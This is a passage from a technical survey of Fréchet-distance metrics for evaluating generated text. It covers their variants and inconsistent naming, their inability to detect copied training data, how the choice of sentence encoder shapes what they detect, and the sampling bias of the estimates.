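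BERT came out a few months after the 2018 papers and soon replaced InferSent in some versions of the metric. Montahaei, Alihosseini and Soleymani Baghshah (2019) proposed the Fréchet BERT Distance in *Jointly Measuring Diversity and Quality in Text Generation Models*. They seem to have had the idea independently, since they cite neither earlier paper and state that nobody had yet proposed proper metrics for text generators. They used BERT's pooled features as the embedding, a vector intended for classification that has the same length for any input.

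They also took the square root of the whole formula. This changes how far apart two generators' scores are, but never which score is lower. On a set of image captions, real text scored 0.460 and an ordinary language model scored 1.971, about 4.3 times as much. Without the square root, the language model's score would be about 18 times that of real text.

On the same captions, RankGAN, another GAN for text, scored better than the language model on BLEU for sequences of up to four words (0.569 against 0.507) but worse on Self-BLEU (0.583 against 0.425). Choosing between the models with only these two scores requires deciding how much diversity to give up for a gain in quality. The Fréchet BERT Distance combines quality and diversity into one score, which is better for the language model (1.971) than for RankGAN (3.574), but it uses a fixed trade-off between the two that nobody chose deliberately.

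To check whether that answer was reasonable, Montahaei and colleagues varied each generator's temperature, which controls how random its word choices are. They plotted BLEU against Self-BLEU to see which generators were consistently better over a wide range of temperatures. Ranking the generators by their distance at the normal temperature nearly always gave the same order as the plots. But they compared only four generators, and BLEU and Self-BLEU have the weaknesses found in the MultiNLI tests.

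### The Embedding version and sentence length

In *Training Language GANs from Scratch*, de Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues (2019) used Google's general-purpose Universal Sentence Encoder and renamed the metric the Fréchet Embedding Distance to make the change clear. They aimed to train a text GAN, which they called ScratchGAN, without first training it as an ordinary language model.

Samples from ScratchGAN give an idea of what the values mean. Early in training on news sentences, the model produced random strings of words and had a distance of 0.54. Later, its output contained recognisable fragments of news and the distance was 0.034. By the end of training, the distance was 0.018. One of the final samples begins "Six months before Britain were the UK leaving the EU we will benefit". The vocabulary and subject suit a news corpus, but the sentence makes no sense, even though the distance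 had fallen thirtyfold.

On sentences from Wikipedia, ScratchGAN had a lower Fréchet distance than an ordinary language model, though the language model did better on the scores that measure predictability and coverage. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues interpret this as a tradeoff, with ScratchGAN having slightly better global consistency but worse local consistency. Model selection could also explain the result, because each model did better on the measure used to select it. They saved ScratchGAN every 1,000 training steps and kept the version with the lowest Fréchet distance to the validation data, but they chose the language model by how well it predicted that data.

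De Masson d'Autume and colleagues also found that the distance depends on sentence length. For each length, they compared 10,000 real news sentences of exactly that length with 10,000 validation sentences of all lengths. The distance was somewhat higher for sentences much shorter or longer than average, even though people had written all of them. They call the effect small, but they compared only models whose sentence lengths matched the real data. ScratchGAN generated too few very short and very long sentences to match until they gave its discriminator explicit information about word positions.

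It is debatable whether this is a fault. Sentence length is a property of a corpus, so a generator that gets it wrong does differ from the real text. Short news sentences probably also differ from long ones in content, and the test does not separate content from length. In practice, though, a generator with better sentences could score worse than a weaker one merely because it stops too early. No sentence in the news corpus had more than 50 words or punctuation marks, so the test does not cover whole documents.

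### The dialogue version

*Assessing Dialogue Systems with Distribution Distances* (Xiang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) adapted the metric to conversation. A question such as "What did you do at the weekend?" has many good answers, so comparing a system's reply with one human reply is often unfair. The adapted metric compares a collection of system replies with a collection of human replies, so no particular reply has to match.

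Sentence embeddings of the replies alone would not capture whether each reply fits its question. A system could give human replies to the wrong questions and still produce a collection that matched the human one. Xiang and colleagues therefore joined each question to its reply and encoded the two together. Replies to the wrong questions will then change the embeddings if the encoder is sensitive to the mismatch. For the embedding, they used the vector that BERT, or its successor RoBERTa, produces for a special marker at the start of the text, without training either model further. They had only 60 to 150 samples per dialogue corpus, compared with the 10,000 sentences of the earlier studies. They judged the metric by how well it agreed with human ratings of whole systems, and the RoBERTa version agreed more closely than the BERT version.

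The formula printed in their paper leaves the difference between the means unsquared. This can change the ranking of systems, whereas taking the square root of the whole formula cannot. Suppose system A has a mean difference of 0.2 and a covariance part of 0.3, while system B has 0.5 and 0.05. The usual formula gives A 0.04 + 0.3 = 0.34 and B 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30, so B is better. Without the square, A gets 0.50 and B 0.55, so A is better. The code may differ from the printed formula, so anyone comparing results needs to check it.

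### One metric, many names

A metric's name doesn't reliably show how it was calculated. Cífka and colleagues abbreviated their Fréchet InferSent Distance to "FID", the same as the image metric. Semeniuta and colleagues preferred plain "Fréchet Distance" because they expected better encoders to replace InferSent. Lan and colleagues list the dialogue version as a corpus-level metric called Fréchet BERT Distance, a name Montahaei and colleagues had already used for their own metric. *Collaborative Training of GANs in Continuous and Discrete Spaces for Text Generation* (Kim, Won and colleagues, 2020) reports a "Fréchet InferSent Distance" calculated with the Universal Sentence Encoder. *Distribution Aware Metrics for Conditional Natural Language Generation* uses MiniLM, a small sentence encoder, for its "Frechet BERT Distance".

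| Paper | Name in the paper | Encoder | Printed formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cífka and colleagues | Fréchet InferSent Distance (FID) | InferSent | Described in words |
| Semeniuta and colleagues | Fréchet Distance (FD) | InferSent | Same as for images |
| Montahaei and colleagues | Fréchet BERT Distance (FBD) | BERT, pooled features | Square root of the whole |
| De Masson d'Autume and colleagues | Fréchet Embedding Distance (FED) | Universal Sentence Encoder | Described in words |
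| Kim and colleagues | Fréchet InferSent Distance (FD) | Universal Sentence Encoder | Described in words |
| Xiang and colleagues | Fréchet BERT Distance (FBD) | BERT or RoBERTa, on question and reply | Mean difference not squared |
| *Distribution Aware Metrics for Conditional Natural Language Generation* | Frechet BERT Distance | MiniLM | Mean difference not squared |

Scores from different rows of the table are not comparable. On SNLI, Semeniuta and colleagues measured 0.273 for an ordinary language model, and Kim and colleagues measured 0.010 for theirs. The models and text preparation differed, but the change of encoder is probably the main reason for the large gap. A reader who took both numbers as "Fréchet InferSent Distance" would think the second model was 27 times closer to real text.

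Differences between models in one paper can also be too small to mean much. On SNLI, Kim and colleagues report a distance of 0.008 ± 0.001 for their GAN and 0.010 ± 0.002 for the language model, where ± gives the spread between runs. On image captions, the distances were 0.235 ± 0.004 and 0.245 ± 0.003, a clearer lead for the GAN.

### Memorised text

Semeniuta and colleagues concede that the metric cannot detect overfitting. A model that stores its training sentences and repeats them at random would score perfectly, as it would on BLEU and both language model scores. Copied sentences are real sentences, so their embeddings have almost the same mean and covariance as those of any other sample from the corpus.

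A program that copied its training data would have come first in two published studies. To show what a good score looks like, Cífka and colleagues scored training sentences as if a model had generated them. The sentences got 0.419, better than any model in the comparison (even two sets of real text do not score exactly zero). Montahaei and colleagues obtained their 0.460 for real captions in the same way.

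Researchers have to check for copying separately. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues looked up the training sentences closest to some of ScratchGAN's samples, both by wording and by embedding, and found similar themes but different phrasing. They also searched for long word sequences from the training set. ScratchGAN's sentences had fewer matches of five or more words than either the ordinary language model's sentences or real sentences outside the training set.

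Lee and Ha (2023), in *Unsupervised Text Embedding Space Generation Using Generative Adversarial Networks for Text Synthesis*, reported a score for copying next to the Fréchet BERT Distance. Their data synthesis ratio combines the share of generated sentences that do not reproduce a training sentence with the share that are unique within the output:

DSR = 2 × R_new × R_unique / ( R_new + R_unique )

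Short sentences such as "I'm fine" can match training sentences by coincidence, so only copies longer than two-thirds of the maximum length count against a model. One older method, which rewards a generator for high BLEU, had an R_new of 0.555, meaning that almost half of its sentences were copied from the training data.

The ratio revealed a second problem when Lee and Ha compared two versions of their own GAN. The version with added random noise had the better Fréchet BERT Distance, 2.274 against 2.899, but only 72.7% of its sentences were unique, compared with 93.6% for the version without noise. The distance is supposed to fall when diversity improves, but here it was lower for the more repetitive generator. Its sentences may have been more typical, by enough to outweigh the repetition, but the distance combines both effects in one number, so it cannot confirm this.

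Semeniuta and colleagues noted that the metric does not separate poor quality from poor coverage. *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* (2026) still makes the same criticism of FID and similar metrics, because one number cannot distinguish different kinds of failure.

### Use in 2025 and 2026

Most of this evidence comes from generators that are now obsolete. The 2018 and 2019 studies tested small language models and GANs on single sentences, and much of the output was visibly broken. Large language models rarely drop words or write "whiteing". Evidence that a metric can distinguish broken text from fluent English doesn't establish that it can distinguish between two fluent collections.

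The distance is still used, often to check synthetic text meant to replace private documents. Ramesh, Smolyak and colleagues (2025) include it in their toolkit for this purpose, *SynthTextEval*, under the name "Fréchet Inception Distance", although it uses no Inception network. In one demonstration, they trained a language model on European court cases and had it write synthetic ones, once without privacy protection and once with differential privacy. Differential privacy adds noise during training to limit what the model can reveal about any single case. They compared both synthetic collections with the training cases, using unseen real cases as a reference.

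| Text | Fréchet distance (lower is better) | MAUVE (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases, unseen | 0.788 | 0.941 |
| Synthetic, no privacy protection | 0.797 | 0.485 |
| Synthetic, with privacy protection | 0.790 | 0.831 |

The synthetic cases were less than half as long as the real ones on average and contained about half as many different words, yet by the Fréchet distance they were practically as good. MAUVE, a corpus-level score that compares how real and generated texts fill clusters of embeddings, did show a difference between real and synthetic text, but it is not clearly the better guide to usefulness. A classifier trained on the unprotected cases to identify the country of a real case reached an F1 score of 0.96 out of 1, compared with 0.54 for one trained on the protected cases. The Fréchet distance was nearly the same for both collections, and MAUVE gave the less useful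 protected cases the better score.

*DP-RFT* (2026) also reports the distance as "FID" for synthetic versions of private documents. Its proposed method had a lower distance than the same language model without the extra training, but a rival method, Aug-PE, had an even lower one on medical abstracts and chatbot conversations. The paper suggests that this may be because Aug-PE explicitly optimises the distance. A large language model (LLM) used as a judge preferred the new method's wording and tone on every dataset. The Fréchet distance is a less independent test of a system optimised for it, just as the Inception Score was for images adjusted to raise it.

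## What the sentence encoder lets a metric see

A text metric that compares embeddings can detect only the differences that the encoder preserves. If two sentences have the same embedding, swapping one for the other leaves the score unchanged, whichever formula the evaluator uses. Which differences the encoder preserves depends on its training and on how it combines the words of a text into one vector.

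### A limit on every distance

The data-processing inequality states this limit mathematically. According to *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017), transforming data "can only reduce the ability to distinguish" between two probability distributions. Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, apply the inequality to text metrics:

D( P_T || G_T ) ≤ D( P || G )

P is the distribution of real texts, G is the distribution of generated texts, and T is the encoder. P_T and G_T are the distributions of their embeddings. D can be any f-divergence. This family of measures includes the KL divergence and the distributional discrepancy that Cai and colleagues estimated with a classifier.

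Suppose 90% of real reviews read "The soup was better than the salad" and 10% read "The salad was better than the soup", while a generator produces the two in the opposite proportions. The distributional discrepancy between the real and generated reviews is ½(0.8 + 0.8) = 0.8, close to the maximum of 1. An encoder that only counts words gives both sentences the same vector, so the discrepancy between the embedded distributions is 0.

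The Fréchet distance is not an f-divergence and has no such ceiling. Multiplying every embedding by 10 makes the distance 100 times larger. Like any distance, it is zero when two corpora have identical distributions of embeddings.

An encoder can also keep a difference but make it very small. If it shrinks to a tenth the feature that records which dish was better, that feature contributes a hundredth as much to the Fréchet distance. With a limited number of texts, random variation in the other features can then hide the difference.

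Some encoders process only the start of a long text. *ACTG-ARL* (2025) lists the default limits of five encoders that researchers had used to score synthetic documents. None processes more than 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), and one, stsb-roberta-base-v2, stops at 75, so gibberish after the 75th token would not affect the score. *ACTG-ARL* also scored one synthetic dataset with several encoders, and the weaker ones gave it a higher MAUVE score than the newer Qwen3-Embedding-4B did. This would be expected if the weaker encoders discard more, but the inequality does not guarantee it, because it compares each encoder with the original text and not with other encoders.

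### InferSent and word order

InferSent, the encoder used in the first Fréchet distances for text, learned from SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labelled by whether the second sentence follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither. *Semantic similarity estimation for domain specific data using BERT and other techniques* (Prashanth, 2019) describes the training. The same bidirectional LSTM encodes both sentences, and max pooling turns each into a vector, u or v. A classifier then predicts the label from u, v, their element-wise product and their element-wise absolute difference. Training therefore rewards InferSent only for keeping information that helps predict the three labels.

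Dasgupta, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Compositionality in Sentence Embeddings*, tested whether sentence embeddings capture who did what to whom, using comparisons. For example, "The woman is more cheerful than the man" contradicts "The man is more cheerful than the woman", although the words are identical. They generated thousands of such pairs, half contradictions and half entailments. When both sentences of a pair contained exactly the same words, InferSent with its classifier was right 50.37% of the time. A classifier given only the average of the word vectors got 50.0%, the most it could get, because it cannot distinguish the two orders. InferSent was right 84.84% of the time on ordinary SNLI pairs.

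The training data explain much of this failure. A third of all SNLI pairs are contradictions, but only 8.5% of the 1,000 pairs with the most words in common are. A network that learns to treat shared words as a sign of no contradiction is therefore usually right on SNLI. Dasgupta and colleagues found similar shortcuts for opposites and negation. Among SNLI pairs that contain a word and its opposite, 61.2% are contradictions, and InferSent tended to predict a contradiction when one sentence had "more" and the other "less", even if the two sentences meant the same thing.

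This tests the embedding and the classifier together, so the embedding could contain information about word order that the classifier does not use. InferSent's outputs were not quite symmetrical between the two orders, which shows that the classifier does use a little of the information about word order. But Semeniuta and colleagues, who used the embeddings without that classifier, also found only a weak response to swapped words. Both results suggest that a metric based on InferSent would largely fail to detect when a generator mixes up subjects and objects.

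Much of what InferSent keeps may not come from its training. Wieting and Kiela (2019), in *No Training Required*, fed pretrained word vectors into networks with random weights and trained only a simple classifier on the output. Across ten tasks, including sentiment, question types and paraphrase, the best random network trailed InferSent by an average of 1.7 points. On one task, telling subjective sentences from objective ones, both scored 92.6%. They conclude that most of the power comes from the word vectors.

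Their tasks measure classification, so the result does not apply directly to distances between corpora, but it suggests that a Fréchet distance on InferSent embeddings responds mainly to vocabulary. That would still improve on BLEU's exact matching, because word vectors place "soup" near "stew".

### The Universal Sentence Encoder and BERT

Google's Universal Sentence Encoder comes in two versions. Prashanth explains that the simpler one averages the vectors of single words and adjacent word pairs, then passes the average through a small network. Word order can therefore affect the embedding only through the pairs. The other version uses a transformer, which adjusts each word's vector according to all the other words and their order before combining the vectors. Google trained both versions on several tasks at once, including one based on neighbouring sentences and one that matches a conversational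 message to its reply. These tasks favour embeddings that preserve the subject and the kind of remark more than the exact wording, since many different replies suit the same message.

BERT learned from books and Wikipedia, without human labels. It was trained to predict hidden tokens, about 15% of the total, from the words on both sides, and to predict whether one passage followed another. Predicting hidden words rewards detailed knowledge of grammar and word choice, but it applies to individual tokens. Only the passage task directly trains the vector at the start of the text, which many versions of the metric use as the sentence embedding. Because that task is about whether two passages belong together, the vector may not show whether either is well written.

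RoBERTa has almost the same design as BERT but was trained on more data and without BERT's next-sentence prediction task. On a set of empathetic conversations, Xiang and colleagues found that switching from BERT to RoBERTa raised the rank correlation between their Fréchet distance and human ratings from 0.427 to 0.864. They suggested that RoBERTa's embeddings are closer to the Gaussian distribution that the formula assumes.

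Their own figures give this explanation little support. On a normality test where 1 means a perfect fit, BERT averaged 0.65 and RoBERTa 0.68 for those conversations. The gap was much wider on the Convai2 corpus, 0.60 against 0.73, yet the rank correlation with human ratings was 0.800 for both encoders. BERTScore, which compares individual words and does not assume a Gaussian distribution, also improved with RoBERTa on the empathetic conversations. It seems more likely that RoBERTa's embeddings contain more of what the raters cared about, although comparisons of so few dialogue systems are noisy.

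### Sentence-BERT and E5

BERT's training did not require similar sentences to have similar embeddings. Sentence-BERT trains BERT further on sentence pairs so that sentences with related meanings have embeddings that are close together. E5 was trained on a large number of related text pairs, such as a question and its answer, to make the embeddings in each pair closer to each other than to those of unrelated texts.

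When an encoder is trained to find a text's partner among thousands of unrelated texts, the most useful clue is usually the subject. A passage with its sentences in the wrong order still answers the same question, so this training does little to make the encoder sensitive to sentence order. In *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues tested three recent encoders of this type, including a version of E5 built on a language model with 7 billion parameters. All three responded somewhat more to reversed causes and effects than to harmless paraphrases, but never by a reliable margin. Adding an instruction to represent the passage's logical coherence did not change this.

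*DialFork* (2026) found a similar weakness in conversations. It tested how well seven encoders ranked altered copies of a dialogue by how far they departed from the original. When each dialogue was reduced to a single embedding, the ranking from Qwen3-Embedding, a strong general-purpose encoder, had a rank correlation of only 0.519 with the correct order. D2F, which was trained on the flow of dialogues, reached 0.747. The copies shared most of their content with the originals, so an encoder that mainly records content placed them close together.

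The gap nearly disappeared when *DialFork* encoded each turn separately and used its own method to match the turns. All seven encoders then scored between 0.812 and 0.845. The individual turns evidently contained enough information, but a single embedding of the whole dialogue lost much of it. The amount of text in each vector can therefore matter as much as the choice of encoder.

### Hidden states of large language models

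Many recent metrics take their embeddings from a language model such as GPT-2. These models process text from left to right, so only the vector at the last token can reflect the whole text, and evaluators often use that one. But that vector is trained to help predict the next token, which usually depends more on the last few sentences than on details from the first paragraph.

*SOL* (2026) found that MAUVE, when based on a model's last hidden state, did not detect the damage from replacing random tokens near the beginning of texts. A generator that started badly and ended well could therefore get a good score.

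Last-token vectors can also depend strongly on properties that an evaluator may not care about. *GEMCo* (2026), a study of counselling conversations, used the last-token state of the language model Ministral-8B. It split real messages into a shorter and a longer half and compared the two with MAUVE. The score was only 0.060, where 1 means the collections are indistinguishable. Long messages probably also differ in content, but a generator that wrote good messages of the wrong length would do badly on this metric.

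Size alone does not solve the problem of who did what to whom. Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, compared sentences such as these:

- "The lawyer saved the author" (the original)
- "The author was saved by the lawyer" (same meaning, different grammar)
- "The author saved the lawyer" (opposite roles, same grammar)

They measured how close the embeddings of such sentences were in BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and Persimmon (8 billion). The similarity of the embeddings reflected grammar but not whether the roles were the same or reversed, although human similarity ratings did reflect the roles. Averaging the vectors of all tokens instead of using one gave much the same result.

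Some of the models' attention heads, the parts of a transformer that pass information between words, reliably distinguished the roles. But Denning and colleagues found little information about the roles in the hidden states, which are what the metrics use. A model may therefore be able to answer a question about the roles in a sentence correctly even though its embedding of that sentence is nearly useless for telling them apart.

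### The 2018 and 2026 encoder comparisons

Early evidence gave some reason to think that the encoder hardly mattered. In their topic-removal test, Semeniuta and colleagues replaced InferSent with both versions of the Universal Sentence Encoder, got comparable results from all three, and called the metric robust to the choice of encoder. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues repeated the claim a year later when they switched encoders.

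The curves from InferSent and the Universal Sentence Encoder had similar shapes but different scales. Semeniuta and colleagues had to multiply the Universal Sentence Encoder distances by 10 to show both on the same chart, so scores from the two encoders are not interchangeable.

Franca and Tong tested the choice of encoder much more directly. They compared 1,024 texts from each of 16 generators (12 trained models and four deliberately crude programs) with 1,024 real web texts. Most of the trained models were diffusion language models, which refine many positions in a text at once instead of writing it word by word. Franca and Tong scored every generator with all 20 combinations of five encoders and four distances. The encoders were GPT-2-large, BERT, RoBERTa, E5 and MPNet (a model from the Sentence-BERT family). The distances were MAUVE, the Fréchet distance, and two that compare pairs of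 embeddings, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) and energy distance.

With the encoder fixed, the distances ranked the generators almost identically. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, ranged from 0.922 to 0.997 across pairs of distances and averaged 0.970. Changing the encoder moved several trained models considerably in the ranking. For example, ELF-M fell from second place to ninth. Franca and Tong conclude that the choice of encoder matters far more than the choice of distance.

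The four crude programs inflate the average somewhat. One of them only cycles through the 400 most common tokens, so almost any metric will put it near the bottom. If two metrics agreed on the last four places and ranked the other 12 generators at random, their expected correlation would still be 0.58. But the main finding still holds, because even if all the disagreement reflected in the 0.970 correlation was among the 12 trained models, the correlation for those models alone would be about 0.93.

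A more serious difficulty is that a high average correlation can hide a large change in one model's rank. If ELF-M fell from second to ninth, the next seven models each moved up one place, and nothing else changed, the correlation between the two rankings would be 0.918, barely below the lowest value for two distances with the same encoder. The way Franca and Tong prepared the embeddings may also have helped the distances agree. They reduced every embedding to 128 features and rescaled them so that each had the same variance in the real texts. Without that step, distances that react differently to large and small features might disagree more.

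The two studies do not really contradict each other, because the 2018 test was much easier. Removing all the fiction from a corpus changes its vocabulary, and any encoder built on good word vectors should detect this. The test also applied one kind of damage at a time, so each encoder only had to give a higher distance when more topics were missing. Real generators differ in several ways at once. One might cover too few topics while another puts words in the wrong order. Two encoders that respond equally well to missing topics could still rank these generators differently if only one also responds to word order.

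The 2018 paper already gave evidence of this when Semeniuta and colleagues named InferSent as the cause of the metric's weak response to swapped words. If a better encoder can change what the metric detects, the metric is robust to the choice of encoder only for some kinds of damage.

### CHORD: asking a model about coherence

Liu, Zhu and colleagues built their metric, CHORD, around the choice of embedding. It is meant to detect incoherent text, such as a passage whose sentences are individually fluent but contradict one another. CHORD inserts each passage into a fixed prompt that ends with the words "considering its coherence and ordering of its ideas, means in one word:" and runs it through the language model Qwen3.5-27B. It uses the hidden state at the prompt's last token, from the third-to-last layer, as a vector of 5,120 numbers, without having the model generate an answer. CHORD compares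 the vectors of generated and human texts using MMD.

The prompt makes the model predict, at the last token, a word that sums up the passage's coherence, so information from the whole text becomes relevant. Without the prompt, the model only has to continue the passage, and the most recent words are the most useful. Using the prompt requires no further training.

Liu and colleagues checked this with a 9-billion-parameter model by inserting one off-topic sentence at the start, middle or end of a passage. With the ordinary last-token vector, the response was 16.4 times as strong for a sentence at the end as for one at the start. The coherence prompt reduced this ratio to 1.7. A general prompt that asked for the passage's meaning in one word reduced it to 2.3, so most of the improvement came from asking for any summary.

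To find out whether the embedding or the distance mattered more, they paired each of four kinds of embeddings with each of four distances. The embeddings came from prompted Qwen, GPT-2, BERT and ELECTRA (a relative of BERT trained to spot replaced words). The distances were MMD, energy distance, the Fréchet distance and the cluster-based distance behind MAUVE. They tested each combination on nine kinds of damage, ranging from shuffled words to contradictions. They counted a kind of damage as detected only if the combination reliably responded more strongly to the damaged passages than to harmless paraphrases of them.

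GPT-2 embeddings with MMD detected three of the nine kinds of damage, while prompted Qwen embeddings with MAUVE's distance detected all nine. Across the grid, changing the embedding affected detection much more than changing the distance. This agrees with Franca and Tong's result but rests on different evidence, because Liu and colleagues knew which texts were damaged and did not have to rely on rankings of generators.

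The grid does not show why Qwen did better, because the two models differ in size, training and prompt. In a further experiment that separates some of these differences, Liu and colleagues extracted embeddings from each model in four ways. They tested each version on 40 conditions, which covered the nine kinds of damage at various strengths. Mean pooling averages the vectors of all tokens. The table shows how many conditions each version detected.

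| Model | Parameters | Coherence prompt | General prompt | Last token, no prompt | Mean pooling, no prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.12 billion | 11 | 10 | 14 | 24 |
| GPT-2-medium | 0.36 billion | 9 | 10 | 10 | 24 |
| GPT-2-large | 0.77 billion | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| GPT-2-XL | 1.56 billion | 2 | 2 | 2 | 18 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 27 billion | 38 | 30 | 29 | 26 |

The coherence prompt helped Qwen but not GPT-2. GPT-2-XL's prompted embeddings responded reliably more to harmless paraphrases than to damage in 27 of the 40 conditions. The prompt does not help a model that cannot follow it, and the extra words may make the embeddings worse. Qwen3.5-0.8B is smaller than GPT-2-XL but detected the damage in 20 conditions with the same prompt, so size alone does not explain the difference. Liu and colleagues could not tell whether it came from instruction training, the training data or the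 architecture.

With mean pooling (last column), the smallest GPT-2 detected 24 conditions, almost as many as the 26 detected by Qwen, which has more than 200 times as many parameters. Much of GPT-2's poor performance therefore comes from using its last token, which is also MAUVE's default. With mean pooling, GPT-2 would probably have detected more kinds of damage in the grid than the three it did.

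The wording of the prompt determines which differences stand out. When Liu and colleagues asked about grammar instead of coherence, the embeddings were about as sensitive to shuffled words and repeated sentences but much less sensitive to contradictions. Prompts about topic, sentiment or overall quality worked less well for every category of damage. In a small test of safety, Liu and colleagues replaced 5% of the safe replies in a collection with unsafe ones. CHORD detected the change, and a prompt about safety made it easier to distinguish from harmless replacements.

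This flexibility also limits what we can conclude from the ablation. The nine kinds of damage were chosen to test coherence, and CHORD's prompt is also about coherence. Another embedding might be better for judging a generator whose main fault is dull or inaccurate writing.

### What task fine-tuning adds and costs

The older way to make an encoder sensitive to a particular distinction is to fine-tune it on labelled examples, which moves texts with different labels apart in the embedding space. Prashanth tried this on 3,757 pairs of questions from customers of Fidelity, a financial company, to decide whether the two questions in each pair meant the same thing. Fine-tuned BERT was right 80.3% of the time. The best encoder without fine-tuning, the transformer version of the Universal Sentence Encoder, was right 67.7% of the time, about the same as a program that only compared characters (67.6%).

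The comparison favours fine-tuning, since only BERT was trained on the Fidelity data and Prashanth did not test BERT without fine-tuning. Fine-tuned BERT also made mistakes, such as treating a question about finding stocks that are easy to borrow as equivalent to one about stocks that are hard to borrow.

Fine-tuning can also erase distinctions that the new labels do not require. Dasgupta and colleagues trained InferSent further on 40,000 of their comparison pairs. Its accuracy on new comparisons rose from 45.36% to 99.8%, but its accuracy on SNLI fell from 84.84% to 56.37%, where guessing would give about 33%. A new model trained on both collections together scored 84.96% on SNLI and over 99% on the comparisons, so an evaluator can avoid much of the loss by keeping the original examples in the training data.

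A corpus-level metric is most likely to miss differences between texts when its encoder was fine-tuned to predict only a few classes. Fine-tuning an encoder only to separate positive from negative reviews does not require it to distinguish reviews of soup from reviews of the waiter. In the extreme case, its embeddings would contain little more than the two class probabilities, and a Fréchet distance computed from them would be as insensitive to variety within classes as the Inception Score is.

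Few studies in this field directly compare the same encoder before and after further training. The closest comparison comes from the smaller versions of CHORD. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-0.8B to reproduce the embeddings of the 27-billion-parameter model (distillation). The small model detected 20 of the 40 conditions before this training and 38 after it, matching the large model while processing 500 documents in 4.4 seconds instead of 46.5.

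The training targets were another model's embeddings instead of labels, so this is not quite task fine-tuning. The training texts also included the same kinds of damage as the test texts, though the passages were different and a different model had edited them. On text from real generators, the small model matched the large one less closely. Both ranked human text first, GPT-2 second and diffusion-type models last, but their orders differed within the last two groups. Liu and colleagues warn that distilled encoders may be less reliable on unfamiliar kinds of text.

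Evaluators often lack an encoder suited to the purpose of the text. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to making private synthetic data, notes that they rarely have access to embeddings from the model that will eventually use the data, so they use general encoders such as RoBERTa instead.

Fine-tuning also makes scores harder to compare between papers, because each group may use its own labels and training data. Nobody else can reproduce the scores unless the group publishes the trained weights. Prompted encoders are easier to share, but their scores are comparable only if the model, prompt, layer and token all match.

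The problem already exists with public encoders. *ELF* (2026) reports a MAUVE score of 0.831 for the smallest version of its text generator, using embeddings from ModernBERT-large. With GPT-2 embeddings, Franca and Tong report 0.862 for the medium version, and Liu and colleagues report 0.09 for the large version. The versions and sample sizes differ, so the encoder is only one possible reason for the gap. Text length may be another, since the large version's score rose to 0.80 when Liu and colleagues cut its texts to 128 tokens instead of 512.

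## Estimating the distance, and the rivals of the Fréchet formula

The choice of encoder usually matters more than the choice of distance, but an evaluator still has to estimate the distance from a limited number of texts, and the Fréchet formula needs many. Cífka and colleagues used 10,000 sentences to estimate InferSent's covariance, which has 8.4 million distinct entries. The embeddings of those sentences contain 41 million numbers, fewer than five for each entry. Their real training sentences scored 0.4193, about two-thirds of the ordinary language model's 0.6267.

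### Why real text does not score zero

The Fréchet distance cannot be negative. If two samples come from the same source, the true distance is 0, so chance differences between them can only push the estimate up. Statisticians call this systematic error bias.

Suppose an embedding has a single feature with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the evaluator draws two samples of 100 sentences. Each sample's average will typically miss the true mean by about 0.1, and the squared difference between the two averages will be 0.02 on average. With d independent features and n sentences per sample, errors in the means add 2d/n to the distance. Errors in the covariances add about d²/(2n), because there are many more covariances than means to estimate.

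For 4,096 features and 10,000 sentences, this comes to about 0.8 from the means and 840 from the covariances. The total variance of the features is 4,096, so two samples of the same text would appear to differ by about a fifth of the total variance. The real bias is smaller relative to the total variance because InferSent's features are neither independent nor equally variable.

The same thing happens with images. *Demystifying MMD GANs* (Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues, 2018) compared the training and test images of CIFAR-10, which should have a distance close to 0. With 10,000 images per sample, FID was about 8.1 and still falling as the samples grew. The paper also proved that no unbiased estimator of FID exists.

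The bias shrinks as the sample grows, so scores are comparable only if they use the same number of texts. Even then, they can rank generators in the wrong order. Suppose one generator reproduces the real distribution perfectly, while another has the right means but a standard deviation 10% too small on each of 4,096 independent features. The true distances are 0 and about 41. With 10,000 sentences per sample, the perfect generator scores about 840 and the narrower one about 800, because a smaller spread also produces smaller sampling errors. The perfect generator gets the lower score only above roughly 20,000 sentences per sample.

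Bińkowski and colleagues constructed a similar case with 2,048 features, in which estimates from even 50,000 samples reliably ranked two models in the wrong order. Repeated estimates also agreed closely while still far from the true value, so a small spread does not show that a score is accurate.

*Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them* (2019) proposes correcting the bias by extrapolation. Most of the bias is proportional to 1/n, so an evaluator can calculate the distance at several sample sizes, plot it against 1/n, and extend the line to 1/n = 0. If a generator scores 0.60 with 5,000 sentences and 0.50 with 10,000, the line reaches 0.40 for an infinite sample. Fitting a separate line for each generator also removes most of the difference in bias between them. The method works only if the samples are large enough for the points to lie on a straight line.

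### Baselines from real text

A simpler precaution is to score real text as well. The evaluator shuffles the reference corpus, splits it in half, and scores one half against the other as if a model had written it. A corpus of 10,000 sentences gives halves of 5,000, so the evaluator should also compare 5,000 generated sentences with one of the halves. Repeating the split at random gives a range of scores for real text. If a generator's score falls inside that range, the metric does not distinguish its output from real text at that sample size.

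Subtracting the baseline from the generator's score is only a rough correction, because the bias depends on the generator. The baseline is more useful for checking how much of a score could be due to sampling. In the court-case demonstration by Ramesh and colleagues, the baseline from unseen real cases was 99% of the worse synthetic collection's score. The whole dataset had only 1,268 real cases, so sampling error may have hidden much of the difference between real and synthetic text.

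Some tasks have far fewer texts than this. In *Distribution Aware Metrics for Conditional Natural Language Generation*, Chan, Ni and colleagues compared sets of captions for the same image, in one test using 5 human captions and 10 generated ones. The embeddings of ten captions can vary in at most nine independent directions, however many features the encoder has, so ten captions are too few to estimate most of the covariance.

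Chan and colleagues also proposed a statistic that needs no covariance. It treats two captions from one set and one from the other as the corners of a triangle. If both sets come from the same source, the side between the two captions from the same set should be the shortest, middle or longest equally often. The statistic adds up how far the frequencies of these three outcomes differ from one-third. In their tests, it was more sensitive with few captions than the usual metrics, which they averaged over captions.

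### What the Gaussian assumption discards

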